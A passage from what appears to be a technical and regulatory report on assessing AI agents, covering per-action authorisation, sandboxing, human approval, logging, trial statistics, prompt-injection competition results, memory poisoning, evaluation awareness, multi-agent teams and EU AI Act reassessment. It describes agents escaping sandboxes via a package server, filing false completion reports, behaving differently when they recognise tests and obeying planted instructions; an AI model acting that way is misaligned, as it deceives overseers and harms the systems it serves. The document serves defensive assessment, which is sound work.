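### Authorisation of each action

Checking an AI agent's access only at login shows little about what it does hours later, such as deleting data. In May 2026, cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* quotes its call for "centralized policy decision points for each action", meaning a service that checks every request against written rules before the agent acts.

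*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) gives an example of such rules for a shopping agent. The agent may place orders but can't reach the shop's administration pages. It may send at most 20 requests an hour, only between 08:00 and 20:00, and each purchase has a maximum value. The permission expires after three months, and the agent can't pass it on. Anything the rules don't allow is forbidden, and a ban overrides a permission.

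The assessor asks for the access rules and sends requests just inside and just outside each limit. If the limit is 20 requests an hour, for example, the assessor sends a 20th and a 21st within the hour. The assessor can also switch off the service that checks the rules. If the agent's requests then go through unchecked, an attacker could bypass the rules just by overloading that service.

A refusal in the log doesn't prove that the interface blocked the action. The system that Kroehl's company runs records a signed "deny", but the business using it decides whether to act on that verdict. The assessor therefore has to check whether the file the agent tried to delete still exists, or whether the money it tried to transfer is still in the account.

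Rules that check each action separately can also miss harmful combinations, such as clearing logs and restarting a service during a break-in. A rule could block log clearing while a security incident is open, but only if someone anticipated the need for it.

### Isolation

NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited rights may gain more access by exploiting a vulnerability or finding a forgotten credential. Isolation limits what the agent can find. Mascellino reports that for higher-risk agents the NCSC recommends a sandbox (a closed environment with only the resources the task needs) and a network that allows only approved connections. The NCSC also advises keeping the agent, its supporting systems and the model on separate infrastructure where possible, and warns that agents may escape a sandbox.

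The assessor asks for the list of approved connections and then, from inside the sandbox, tries to reach the backups, the log store and an outside website. Many cloud machines can also fetch credentials from an internal address, so the assessor should try to get credentials from it. If the address returns an administrator's key, limiting the agent's own credential offers little protection. The assessor should test approved systems too, since OpenAI's models reached the internet through a package server they were meant to use.

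Agents on staff computers are harder to isolate. A coding assistant that runs under an engineer's account can open whatever the engineer can, and its commands look like the engineer's own. NIST suggests running such agents in a tightly controlled container, a sealed-off part of the computer.

### Cutting the server agent's rights

With these mechanisms in place, the company can replace the server agent's single administrator credential with separate rights for each kind of task. The 400 daily tasks might divide as follows:

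| Task | Per day | Rights while the task runs | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs and report problems | 290 | Read logs | None |
| Answer tickets and mail | 98 | Read one ticket or mail thread and reply to its sender | None |
| Restart a service | 6 | Restart that service | An engineer |
| Install an update | 4 | Install approved software on one server | An engineer |
| Delete old files | 2 | Delete in one folder | An engineer |

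None of these tasks involves creating accounts, changing permissions or accessing the backups, so the agent loses those rights. If it deletes the wrong folder, the company can restore the files from a copy that the agent can't reach. The draft certificate's claim about recoverable data was false when the agent had the administrator credential. It could now be true if the company can complete the restoration within four hours.

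The assessor compares this table with the permissions in the cloud account and with several weeks of logs. Any permission the agent hasn't used in 90 days should be justified or removed. The "one folder" limit also needs checking, because a loosely written rule may cover every folder whose name starts with the same letters.

### Twelve approvals or 400

An engineer can review the 12 production changes in two hours a day, at ten minutes each. If the company required approval for all 400 tasks in the same two hours, the engineer would have 18 seconds for each. With about 32 harmless requests for every production change, the engineer would soon start clicking "approve" without reading.

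NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it to a known attack in which criminals send someone login requests until they accept one. SpruceID, an identity-software company, makes a related complaint that the usual way of giving agents access relies heavily on people approving each interaction.

The company can't unsend replies to tickets either, but requiring approval for each one would add 98 approvals a day and bring the fatigue back. It can instead allow the mail tool to send only to the person who wrote in, and hold each reply for ten minutes so that an engineer can cancel a faulty batch. The agent's rights during that task cover only one ticket or thread, so a reply can leak little else.

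An approver needs to see the exact command, the systems it affects and whether a backup exists. The interface should supply these facts, because a summary by the model could repeat the error the approver is supposed to catch. The approval must apply only to the command on the screen. If the agent changes the target folder afterwards, it has to ask again.

The company should also check where approval links are sent. The server agent can read mail, so it could approve its own request if the link goes to a mailbox it can open. Engineers should approve requests with a login that the agent doesn't have. They should never type a password into the conversation when the agent asks for help, since the agent could then act as that engineer.

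For a longer job, an engineer can approve a plan instead of every step. NIST mentions these "flight plans" as one remedy that model companies are working on. For example, an update might consist of saving a copy of the server, installing the software, restarting the service and checking that it works. One approval could cover all four steps on one server, and the interface would refuse any further step.

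The assessor asks for three months of approval records. If engineers approved every request, typically in four seconds, the review probably isn't working. The company can test this by inserting an obviously wrong request, such as one to delete a folder in daily use, and seeing whether the engineer on duty rejects it.

There is some evidence that human attention works. Human review and good security practice limited the damage in one incident, according to the UK AI Security Institute's report, as summarized in *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* from ICAEW, the British accountants' institute. ICAEW adds that, in the report's assessment, human vigilance is more crucial than technical barriers with more capable agents. One incident is thin support for that conclusion, especially since the agents had open internet access and the technical barriers were therefore already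 weak. For the server agent, it makes more sense to use technical limits to leave few enough decisions that an engineer can check each one carefully.

### Logs that separate people from agents

If engineers and the agent share an account, the cloud log might contain the entry "admin deleted /archive/2024 at 02:14", which doesn't show whether an engineer or the agent deleted the folder. A useful entry would record that the server agent deleted the folder for ticket 5512, who opened the ticket, and which engineer approved the deletion at 02:09. It would also include the model version, the credential used and the result the interface returned.

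The cloud account, not the agent, should write this entry and store it where the agent can't change it. Kroehl also describes monitoring software that runs below the agent's program and records violations in a way the agent can't suppress. Booth and colleagues ask how to make such logs tamper-proof and how to tie each action to the person who authorised it, so that this person can't later deny authorising it. They also want agents to log their intent. A model's stated reason for an action may help investigators, but it is also model output and may not be why the action happened.

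The assessor picks 20 production changes from the cloud log and traces each back to a ticket, a requester and an approval. A change with no ticket means someone or something bypassed the process. The assessor then picks 20 closed tickets and looks for the matching actions in the log. This search can expose false reports, such as a ticket marked "backup completed" on a night when the log contains no backup.

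### Whether tight limits make the agent useless

Companies buy agents to handle problems nobody planned for. If a service crashes at night and the agent has to wait for an engineer to approve a restart, it is little more useful than an alarm. People are also tempted to get around tight limits, as the engineer who installed the server agent did.

The main reply is that the agent's rights can vary by task. The agent can read logs all day, and when an update ticket arrives, a separate service can issue a 30-minute credential for one server. NIST describes Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of the common access standard OAuth that allows such detailed, temporary permissions. For emergencies, the company can approve a rule in advance, such as allowing one restart per service per night and waking the engineer if the service crashes again.

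This only works if the agent doesn't set its own access rights. If the agent classifies tickets, a planted instruction could make it label a harmless question as an update. The ticket system should set the category, and someone authorized to order updates should have to confirm it.

Existing tools may not support all of these controls. NIST says companies can already use short-lived, narrowly limited credentials. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that people expect finer control than access systems yet provide. They can both be right, because a large cloud provider may support permissions for a single folder while an old ticket system offers only "user" and "administrator". A company with such a ticket system can put a small program in front of it that accepts only a few kinds of request, or keep the agent out of the system.

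Some tasks will still fall outside every category. If there are eight of these a day, engineers have to do 2% of the work themselves, which is a small amount of extra work to keep administrator rights away from the agent. Other tasks may not need an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to consider alternatives for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. For example, a fixed script could delete old files every night, and instructions in an email could not make it delete anything else.

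### Which checks the three instruments name

The AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 all deal with oversight in some form, but none of them names the access checks.

| Check | AI Act (high-risk systems) | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for each agent | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Authority limited to the requester's | Not named | Not named | Not named |
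| Short-lived credentials | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Authorisation of each action | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Isolation | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Approval before irreversible actions | Human oversight and a way to stop; confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification | Defined processes for human oversight (Map 3.5) | No control requires it |
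| Logs | Automatic event logs | Monitoring during use (Measure 2.4), but no logs | Event logs (A.6.2.8) |
| Logs that separate people from agents | Only for remote biometric identification | Not named | Not named |

An assessor can argue that the instruments' broader provisions on security and risk imply some of the missing checks, but the company can dispute this. NIST's control AC-6 and the control on privileged access rights in ISO/IEC 27001 explicitly mention the problem, but neither was written for software that chooses its own next step. The certificate therefore has to specify details such as the 30-minute credential and the 12 approvals.

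## Testing the agent's behaviour and reading the results

Access limits determine which of the server agent's requests the cloud account accepts. Within those limits, the agent can still delete the wrong old file, install an update on the wrong server or close a ticket without doing the work. A language model can produce different output from the same input, so an assessor has to run the agent many times to find out how often these errors happen.

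### What a clean result proves

Suppose the assessor runs the agent through n simulated production changes and none goes wrong. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor looks for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. An agent with a higher failure rate would pass all n trials less than 5% of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the assessor needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

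Even that rate may be too high for the server agent, which makes 12 production changes a day, or 4,380 a year.

| Trials, all clean | Upper bound on the failure rate | Harmful changes a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 26 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4.4 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.4 |
| 131,000 | 0.0023% | 0.1 |

A company that will accept only one harmful change in ten years needs the 131,000 trials in the last row, which is as many changes as the agent makes in 30 years. Finding that many different jobs is much harder than running the trials, since a year of tickets supplies only 4,380. The trials take 18 days if each simulated change takes ten minutes and 50 copies of the test environment run at once.

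Failures during the test campaign raise the upper bound on the failure rate. In the earlier example, a laboratory ran 500 maintenance jobs and found four wrong deletions. The observed rate is 0.8%, but the upper bound is about 1.8%, so the test doesn't prove that the agent meets a limit of 1%. The risk register lists one false report in a sample of 50 tickets, which is even weaker evidence. The true rate could be as high as 9%, which would mean 36 false reports a day across the agent's 400 daily tasks.

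The assessor should fix the number of trials and the pass mark in advance. An agent that fails on average once in 1,000 changes has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If the company may run ten such campaigns and submit the best one, the chance that at least one is free of failures is 40%. A company that repairs the agent halfway through a campaign has to start counting again, because the earlier trials tested a different agent.

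### Why 3,000 runs may not be 3,000 trials

The formula assumes that each trial is a fresh sample of the agent's real work. If the assessor runs 100 jobs 30 times each, the results may provide little more evidence than running each job once, because the agent may get some jobs right every time and others wrong every time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how consistently 18 models answer 544 questions that people find easy. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly 97.8% of the time on a single try and had a 97.5% chance of getting the same question right four times out of four. If its errors had been independent from one try to the next, the second figure would have been about 91%. Asking this model the same question again therefore added very little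 information.

Most models were less consistent. The five best were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers in a group had to be right (four for each of four variants). Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure. On average across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half came from answers that changed between runs. The assessor therefore needs to test many different jobs and run each one several times.

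The variants also matter because, among the 12 best models, most groups with any failure had failures on only one of the four. The server agent might handle a ticket about one server correctly but fail when the ticket names another server or gives the same facts in a different order. Rewording old tickets is an easy way to find such failures, but four versions of one ticket are not four independent jobs.

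Test results also depend on the model's settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% on the stricter measure at low reasoning effort, which limits how much text a model generates before answering, and 67.6% at the highest setting. If the software company lowers this setting after the test to save money, the result no longer applies to its agent.

These percentages don't predict how often the server agent will fail. Each question required a single answer without tools, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed. About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in reading images, which the server agent rarely has to do. The hiring agent may make such errors more often, because some applicants send scanned CVs.

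### Adding the engineer to the calculation

Because an engineer now approves each production change, the company can prove part of its claim by testing the engineers instead of the model. After 3,000 clean trials, the agent may still request up to 4.4 harmful changes a year. If the engineers miss no more than 2% of harmful requests, about 0.09 a year get through. By the same 3/n rule, the company can show a miss rate of no more than 2% by planting 150 harmful requests among the real ones, provided the engineers reject them all. This brings the total to 3,150 trials instead of 131,000.

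Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the engineers are as likely to catch the agent's real mistakes as the planted ones. If the agent confuses the folders "archive-old" and "archive-old-2", a tired engineer may overlook the difference too. The planted requests should therefore copy mistakes that the agent has made in testing. The company should also spread them out, even though planting one a day takes five months. If half the requests on a given morning were fake, the engineers would soon notice and check more carefully than usual. Each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the company can claim only about 90% confidence in the combined figure.

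### Attackers choose their own inputs

Trials with ordinary tickets reveal almost nothing about prompt injection. An attacker looks for the input most likely to make the agent fail, and can try again after each failure. Suppose a planted instruction works 0.5% of the time. Over 200 independent tries, the probability of at least one success is:

> 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Anyone can send 200 emails to the software company's support address. The hiring agent reads about 15,600 applications a year. If one applicant in 100 plants an instruction with the same 0.5% chance of working, at least one will probably succeed during the year, even if each applicant tries only once.

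Real attackers, however, learn from each attempt, so their attempts aren't independent. The best evidence comes from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers, Britain's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The participants hid instructions in emails, files and web pages that an agent would read. In one scenario, the agent was supposed to check for urgent mail, and the attacker wanted it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

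The participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of 37 scenarios.

The 0.5% success rate is an average over many attacks that hardly ever work and a few that work often. When the researchers reran attacks that had succeeded against Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. An attacker who has found one of these can expect to need about two tries the next time, rather than the 200 that the average suggests. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against the other models, so an attacker could prepare them on one model and use them on another. One set of almost identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

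Dependence between attempts can also help the defender. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach that level. Presumably almost every attack failed on some test cases, while others were broken almost immediately. With Anthropic's safeguards on, the figure after 200 attempts was still 57.1%. The assessor should ask for the result at the number of attempts an attacker could realistically make, and shouldn't extrapolate from a single-attempt figure in either direction.

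The competition provides only limited evidence about a particular company. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to trigger, whereas someone writing to the support address would have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound for single-message attacks. They did not test attackers who adapt over several exchanges with the agent, as the researcher with the "constitution" did in the laboratory study. The 13 models also date from 2025. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model by the US developer Reflection.

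### A score depends on the attacker

Newer models resist the competition's attacks much better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) notes that these attacks now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. An assessor who used only published attacks might conclude that prompt injection was nearly solved.

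The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, then built an automated attacker that adapts to the model's responses, and tried it on 100 new scenarios. The results for Gemini 4 Argon varied widely with the attacker:

| Model running the attack | Tries per scenario | Scenarios in which Gemini 4 Argon resisted every try |
|---|---|---|
| Three weaker Gemini models | 150 | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 87% |
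| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 66% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise the first row or the last, so a test report that gives only the percentage is of little use to a buyer. The buyer also needs to know which attacker the testers used and how many tries it had. Even with the perfect score, the true failure rate could be as high as 3% against the same weak attackers, by the rule of 3/n for 100 scenarios without a breach.

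The figures probably exaggerate the danger to finished products. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model. They also counted harmless actions as breaches if the user had not requested them, such as recording a blood pressure reading while booking a tutor. A model that takes such an action might still refuse to delete a backup. But the server agent routinely deletes old files, so an attacker only has to change which file it deletes.

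The choice of model matters even more. Against three open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, the strongest attacker succeeded in 99% of scenarios. If the server agent runs on one of these models, the assessor should assume that planted instructions will work and rely on the access limits. The researchers advise against relying on the model alone, even if it is one of the most resistant.

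### How the test environment differs from the real one

A test can only catch harm that is visible in the test environment. Suppose the server agent deletes an old file in a copy of the cloud account, and every check afterwards passes because the copy doesn't run month-end billing. In the real account, the billing program reads that file at the end of each month, so the same deletion would cause customers' invoices to fail three weeks later.

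Some benchmarks use a language model to simulate the results of the agent's actions. This is quick and safe, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, notes that the simulation can't reproduce every external side effect. The review recommends reporting the versions of the model and its software, the agent's permissions, the computing budget and the exact boundary between trusted and untrusted input. It also recommends publishing the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks alongside the attack results. Otherwise, an agent that refused every task would look perfectly secure.

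The company can get more realistic results by letting the agent propose production changes for a while without carrying them out. Engineers do the work as before and compare their commands with the agent's. The agent then reads real tickets and the real state of the servers. However, at 12 changes a day, it takes 250 days to collect 3,000 trials, and nobody sees what the agent's commands would have done.

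Tests that end with the task also miss failures that begin when the server agent saves a false note for later sessions. Chu cites an attack that used only queries and got false entries into agents' memories 98.2% of the time. No benchmark in Chu's survey covers this, so the assessor has to write the test. The assessor could plant a false note through a ticket, close the session, and a week later open an unrelated ticket where the note would apply. The agent fails the test if it acts on the note.

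### Models that can tell a test from real work

A test could mislead if the agent recognises it, because the agent may then behave more carefully than usual. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being in an evaluation significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use. So far the company has seen only modest effects on behaviour, but it considers the trend worth watching.

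More trials cannot solve this problem for the assessor. If the agent behaved differently under test, 131,000 clean trials would establish only its failure rate under test. The opposite mistake, treating a real situation as a test, is also possible. In the 2026 test incidents, models attacked real systems that their instructions described as simulated. Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty that such incidents had created.

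The assessor can make the test harder to recognise by using old tickets with their original spelling mistakes, real server names and a normal amount of irrelevant text. The assessor can also compare the test results with logs of live work. Suppose the agent makes one false report in 1,000 test tasks but 15 in 1,000 live tasks. The assessor can't tell from this whether the model recognised the test or the test tickets were too easy, but should use the live figure in either case. This comparison works for frequent, harmless failures but not for rare disasters, because there will be no live figures until one happens.

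### Teams of agents

Good results for each agent don't guarantee good results for a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the cost goal was to spend at most $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both, so the agents had to choose which to sacrifice.

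With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, and the team using the same model scored only 3 points worse on safety than the single agent. With Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model, the gap was about 1 point on the sepsis task and at least 12 on the recommender. An assessor therefore can't work out how a team will behave from tests of its members or from the team's results on a different task.

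The researchers traced much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member treats a problem as someone else's job. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data and to fix the harm when they found it. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. Putting one agent in charge of safety and having the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone helped most reliably.

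The study covers only Claude models, and its tasks force a choice between safety and cost that most maintenance tickets don't involve. Still, the same mechanism could plausibly arise at the software company. If a helpdesk agent starts writing tickets for the server agent, it may pass on a customer's request without checking the customer's rights, leaving that to the server agent. The server agent may then carry out the request because it came from the helpdesk. Each agent could pass its own test, so the assessor has to test them together, with requests that one of them should stop.

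### Few developers publish their tests

A company that buys an agent would like to see such results before paying for its own test campaign, but usually none are public. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined the public documents of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. For 25 agents, the developers disclosed no internal safety results. For 23, the researchers found no information about third-party testing, and they could document such testing for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex.

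Much of what developers publish describes the underlying model rather than the agent. Only four of the agents had their own safety report: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Of the 13 agents that the AI Agent Index website classes as having frontier levels of autonomy, only these four disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent. Vendors of business software tended to present certificates of compliance and data security instead. One of them, HubSpot, named the firm that penetration-tested its agent platform, but published neither the method nor the results.

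Missing documents don't prove that nobody ran tests. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments, so some companies may have results they prefer to keep private. Developers have a fair reason to withhold details, because a list of successful attacks would help attackers, but they can still publish how often attacks succeed. Gray Swan's researchers did so for all 13 models while withholding most of the attack texts.

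The software company can ask its supplier for the full report under a confidentiality agreement. If the supplier refuses, the assessor should treat the agent as untested. Even a good report covers only the supplier's own permissions and test jobs, so the company would still need to run trials with its own tickets.

### Which instrument sets a test method or a pass mark

All three instruments call for testing, but none prescribes how many trials to run or how many failures to allow.

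| Instrument | What it requires or recommends | Who sets the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, for high-risk systems | Testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand (Article 9) | The provider |
| NIST AI RMF | Testing in conditions similar to actual use (Measure 2.3) | The company, through its risk tolerance (Measure 2.6) |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Tests, with criteria for using them (A.6.2.4) | The company |

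The AI Act comes closest, because the provider has to fix its threshold before testing. But Article 9 doesn't specify how certain the provider must be that its system meets the threshold. The hiring agent's vendor, which allowed one misdirected rejection in 1,000, could send 500 test emails, find no errors and report a rate of zero. The assessor would object that 500 clean trials rule out only rates above 0.6%, which is six times the vendor's limit. The vendor could answer that the Act asks for a threshold and that zero is below it. For planted instructions, Article 15 likewise doesn't specify how strong an attacker the agent must withstand, or over how many attempts.

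The server agent's company has even more freedom. Under NIST's framework, it may set its risk tolerance at "no more than one harmful change in ten years" and then test only 500 jobs, which is far too few to prove the claim. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor who understands the statistics can question the plan, but if the company runs the 500 tests as planned and meets its own criteria, the auditor will struggle to find a requirement it has broken.

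A rule could let each company choose its own failure rate, since no single rate would suit both a hospital and a test server, but require every company to demonstrate its chosen rate with 95% confidence. It could also require companies to state the attacker and the number of tries behind any claim about prompt injection.

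## Reassessing the agent after it changes

Test results apply to one combination of model, prompts, tools and credentials, and a company may change several of these within weeks. An agent can also behave differently even if the company changes nothing. The assessor needs to know which changes call for a new assessment and how they would be detected.

### What can change

| Part | Example for the hiring agent | Who can change it |
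|---|---|---|
| Model | A newer version replaces the tested one | Model supplier, vendor |
| Prompts | "Prefer candidates who can start this month" | Vendor, retailer |
| Tools | The agent can now refund travel costs | Vendor, retailer |
| Credentials | Access to one mailbox becomes access to the whole mail server | Retailer's administrator |
| Memory | The agent saves a note about a recruitment agency | The agent, during ordinary work |
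| Surrounding systems | A new applicant database writes dates in a different order | Retailer, other suppliers |

The last kind of change is the easiest to miss because every file in the agent stays the same. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, gives a hospital example. One system scores how risky an operation would be for each patient, and another uses that score to set alarm thresholds on the ward. An update makes the score more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system's maker validated it on the old scores, so the alarms may get worse even though the ward system hasn't changed.

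### When the AI Act requires a new assessment

Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made after the system is on the market or in service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the assessed intended purpose. The hiring agent's vendor judges whether a change is substantial and, if so, normally carries out the new assessment itself.

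Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. CERRE points out that providers can therefore choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider that tests more possible changes at the start does more work initially but needs fewer reassessments later.

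The concept comes from older EU product law, which the European Commission explains in its Blue Guide of 2022. The guide isn't binding, but Nannini and colleagues note that national authorities rely on it heavily. Under the guide, a software update creates a new product if all three of these conditions hold:

1. The update changes the product's original functions, type or performance, and the initial risk assessment did not anticipate this.
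2. The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
3. Someone makes the changed product available or puts it into service.

Updates that don't affect compliance can count as maintenance. Even after a substantial modification, the maker doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects the change doesn't affect. An update that only reduces risk could be substantial under the AI Act but not under the Blue Guide, because the Act's definition has no equivalent of the Blue Guide's second condition. The Commission may clarify such cases, since *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists separate planned guidelines on substantial modification.

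The AI Act's test covers only high-risk systems, so it doesn't restrict changes to the server agent. But if a maker sells that agent as a program, a very similar definition in the Cyber Resilience Act will apply. According to CERRE, the factors in the Commission's draft guidance on that law include whether an update opens new routes for attack or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. An update that let the server agent read mail for the first time would open a new route for attack.

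### Four changes to the hiring agent

Suppose the model supplier releases a new version and the vendor switches to it. CERRE discusses almost the same case, also at a retailer, and concludes that the answer depends on whether the first assessment anticipated the update. The exception for learning systems doesn't help, because the vendor replaced the model and the agent didn't learn anything. The vendor has to rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in the definition. If the plan only says to "update the model from time to time", the update was foreseen but its effect on rankings was not. A better plan would list the tests that any new model has to pass, with separate results for older applicants. The vendor should also specify a fixed version of the model, since some suppliers offer a model name that always points to the newest version.

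Adding a payment tool is easier to classify. If the vendor lets the agent refund travel costs and the first assessment didn't mention payments, all three Blue Guide conditions hold. The agent has a new function, an instruction planted in a CV could now make it send money to an attacker, and the vendor ships the changed agent to customers. The tool also affects compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act, because the vendor has never tested the agent against attacks on payments. The agent now handles applicants' bank details too, and the protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, so the change can put fundamental rights at risk even if a wrong refund of €40 would not. If the retailer adds the tool itself, the retailer takes on the provider's duties.

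Memory builds up more gradually. In six months the agent processes about 7,800 applications and saves notes on them. Several notes record that candidates from one recruitment agency declined offers, and the agent begins to rank that agency's candidates lower. Nannini and colleagues don't regard learning within a single session as a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it. They say the hardest cases include memory that carries over between sessions and gradually shifts the agent's behaviour. The exception for learning systems could cover such memory, but only if the vendor determined in advance how the agent's performance may change. To do that, the vendor could load six months of simulated notes before the first assessment and test the agent in that state. Testing it only with an empty memory would not show how it behaves for the retailer by the sixth month.

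In the fourth case, the agent has always been able to search its mailbox for replies about interviews. In the fourth month, it starts looking up applicants there before ranking them, and one who once asked about parental leave drops down the list. Nobody has installed or added anything, so there is no update to which the Blue Guide's test could apply. Nannini and colleagues call the mismatch between rules written for separate updates and agents that adapt continuously "the deepest structural tension" in the EU's framework.

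The EU AI Act doesn't specify whether "a change to an AI system" in Article 3(23) includes a change in behaviour alone. If it does, the mailbox searches are a substantial modification, because they create a risk of discrimination, and the vendor must repeat the conformity assessment. Otherwise, the system hasn't been modified, and the first assessment missed a risk. The vendor has to act in either case, because Article 20 requires a provider to correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that doesn't comply.

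Small updates can also add up. If monthly updates each lower accuracy by half a percentage point, none of them looks substantial, but after a year the agent is six points less accurate than the version the vendor assessed. CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the rules so that vendors aren't discouraged from improving their systems, but it suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check of the updates' combined effect. Without such a check, a vendor could avoid reassessment indefinitely by keeping each update small. The check need not cost much if the vendor compares each new version with the assessed one instead of the previous month's.

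### Does untraceable drift break the law?

Behavioural drift is a gradual change in what an agent does that nobody deliberately made, such as the lower rankings for one agency's candidates. Nannini and colleagues' conclusion that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift can't satisfy the AI Act rests on four steps:

1. The agent has to keep meeting the high-risk requirements after sale.
2. To know whether it does, the provider must notice when the agent's behaviour leaves the range covered by the conformity assessment.
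3. A provider that can't trace drift can't notice this, because it can't distinguish drift from the normal variation in a model's output.
4. The agent therefore fails the requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs that help identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification, and Article 72 requires monitoring that lets the provider evaluate whether the system still complies. A provider that can't detect drift fails at least the monitoring duty. It may still meet the accuracy and robustness requirements, because an agent can keep ranking people accurately even if its provider can't prove it. This distinction may matter little in practice, since an authority can ask the provider to demonstrate compliance. But Article 12 requires only as much traceability as suits the system's purpose, and Article 72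 requires only proportionate monitoring, so the Act seems to allow some untraced drift.

Taken strictly, the argument also rules out too much. Even a ranking model that never changes will perform differently when the applicants change, for instance after a school reform introduces certificates that were not in its training data. No vendor traces every such effect. Nannini and colleagues add that no published tools yet exist for demonstrating conformity when multi-agent systems drift. If they are right, their argument would ban every high-risk multi-agent system that drifts, however careful its provider, and the Act contains no such ban.

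A narrower and more convincing demand is that the vendor should be able to detect, within a stated time, any shift large enough to breach the thresholds it set under Article 9. A vendor could meet this demand, and an assessor could check whether it had.

The paper calls its conclusion "the current legal position". This was premature in April 2026, when the high-risk requirements were still due to start that August, and they now start in December 2027. Agents already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Drift probably doesn't count as such a change, so an older agent could drift for years without falling under these requirements. In practice, many exemptions may be short because suppliers retire old models, and a vendor that has to move its agent to a new model may well be changing the design.

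### Snapshots, baselines and thresholds

Nannini and colleagues propose a four-part remedy. At set intervals, the provider saves a numbered snapshot of the agent's state, including its tools, its memory and the rules on what it may do. The provider also continuously compares the agent's behaviour with a baseline from the conformity assessment. If the difference exceeds a set threshold, the monitoring software triggers a reassessment. A written procedure then guides the decision on whether the change is a substantial modification.

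Snapshots let the vendor distinguish drift from chance. Suppose the agent ranked a test candidate 4th in March and 19th in September. The vendor loads each snapshot and runs the same CV 20 times. If the March version ranks the candidate between 3rd and 6th and the September version between 15th and 22nd, the agent has drifted. If both versions range from 3rd to 22nd, the two original results differed by chance, and the problem is that the agent ranks the same CV inconsistently. The vendor can also repeat the September runs with an empty memory to find out whether the saved notes caused the change.

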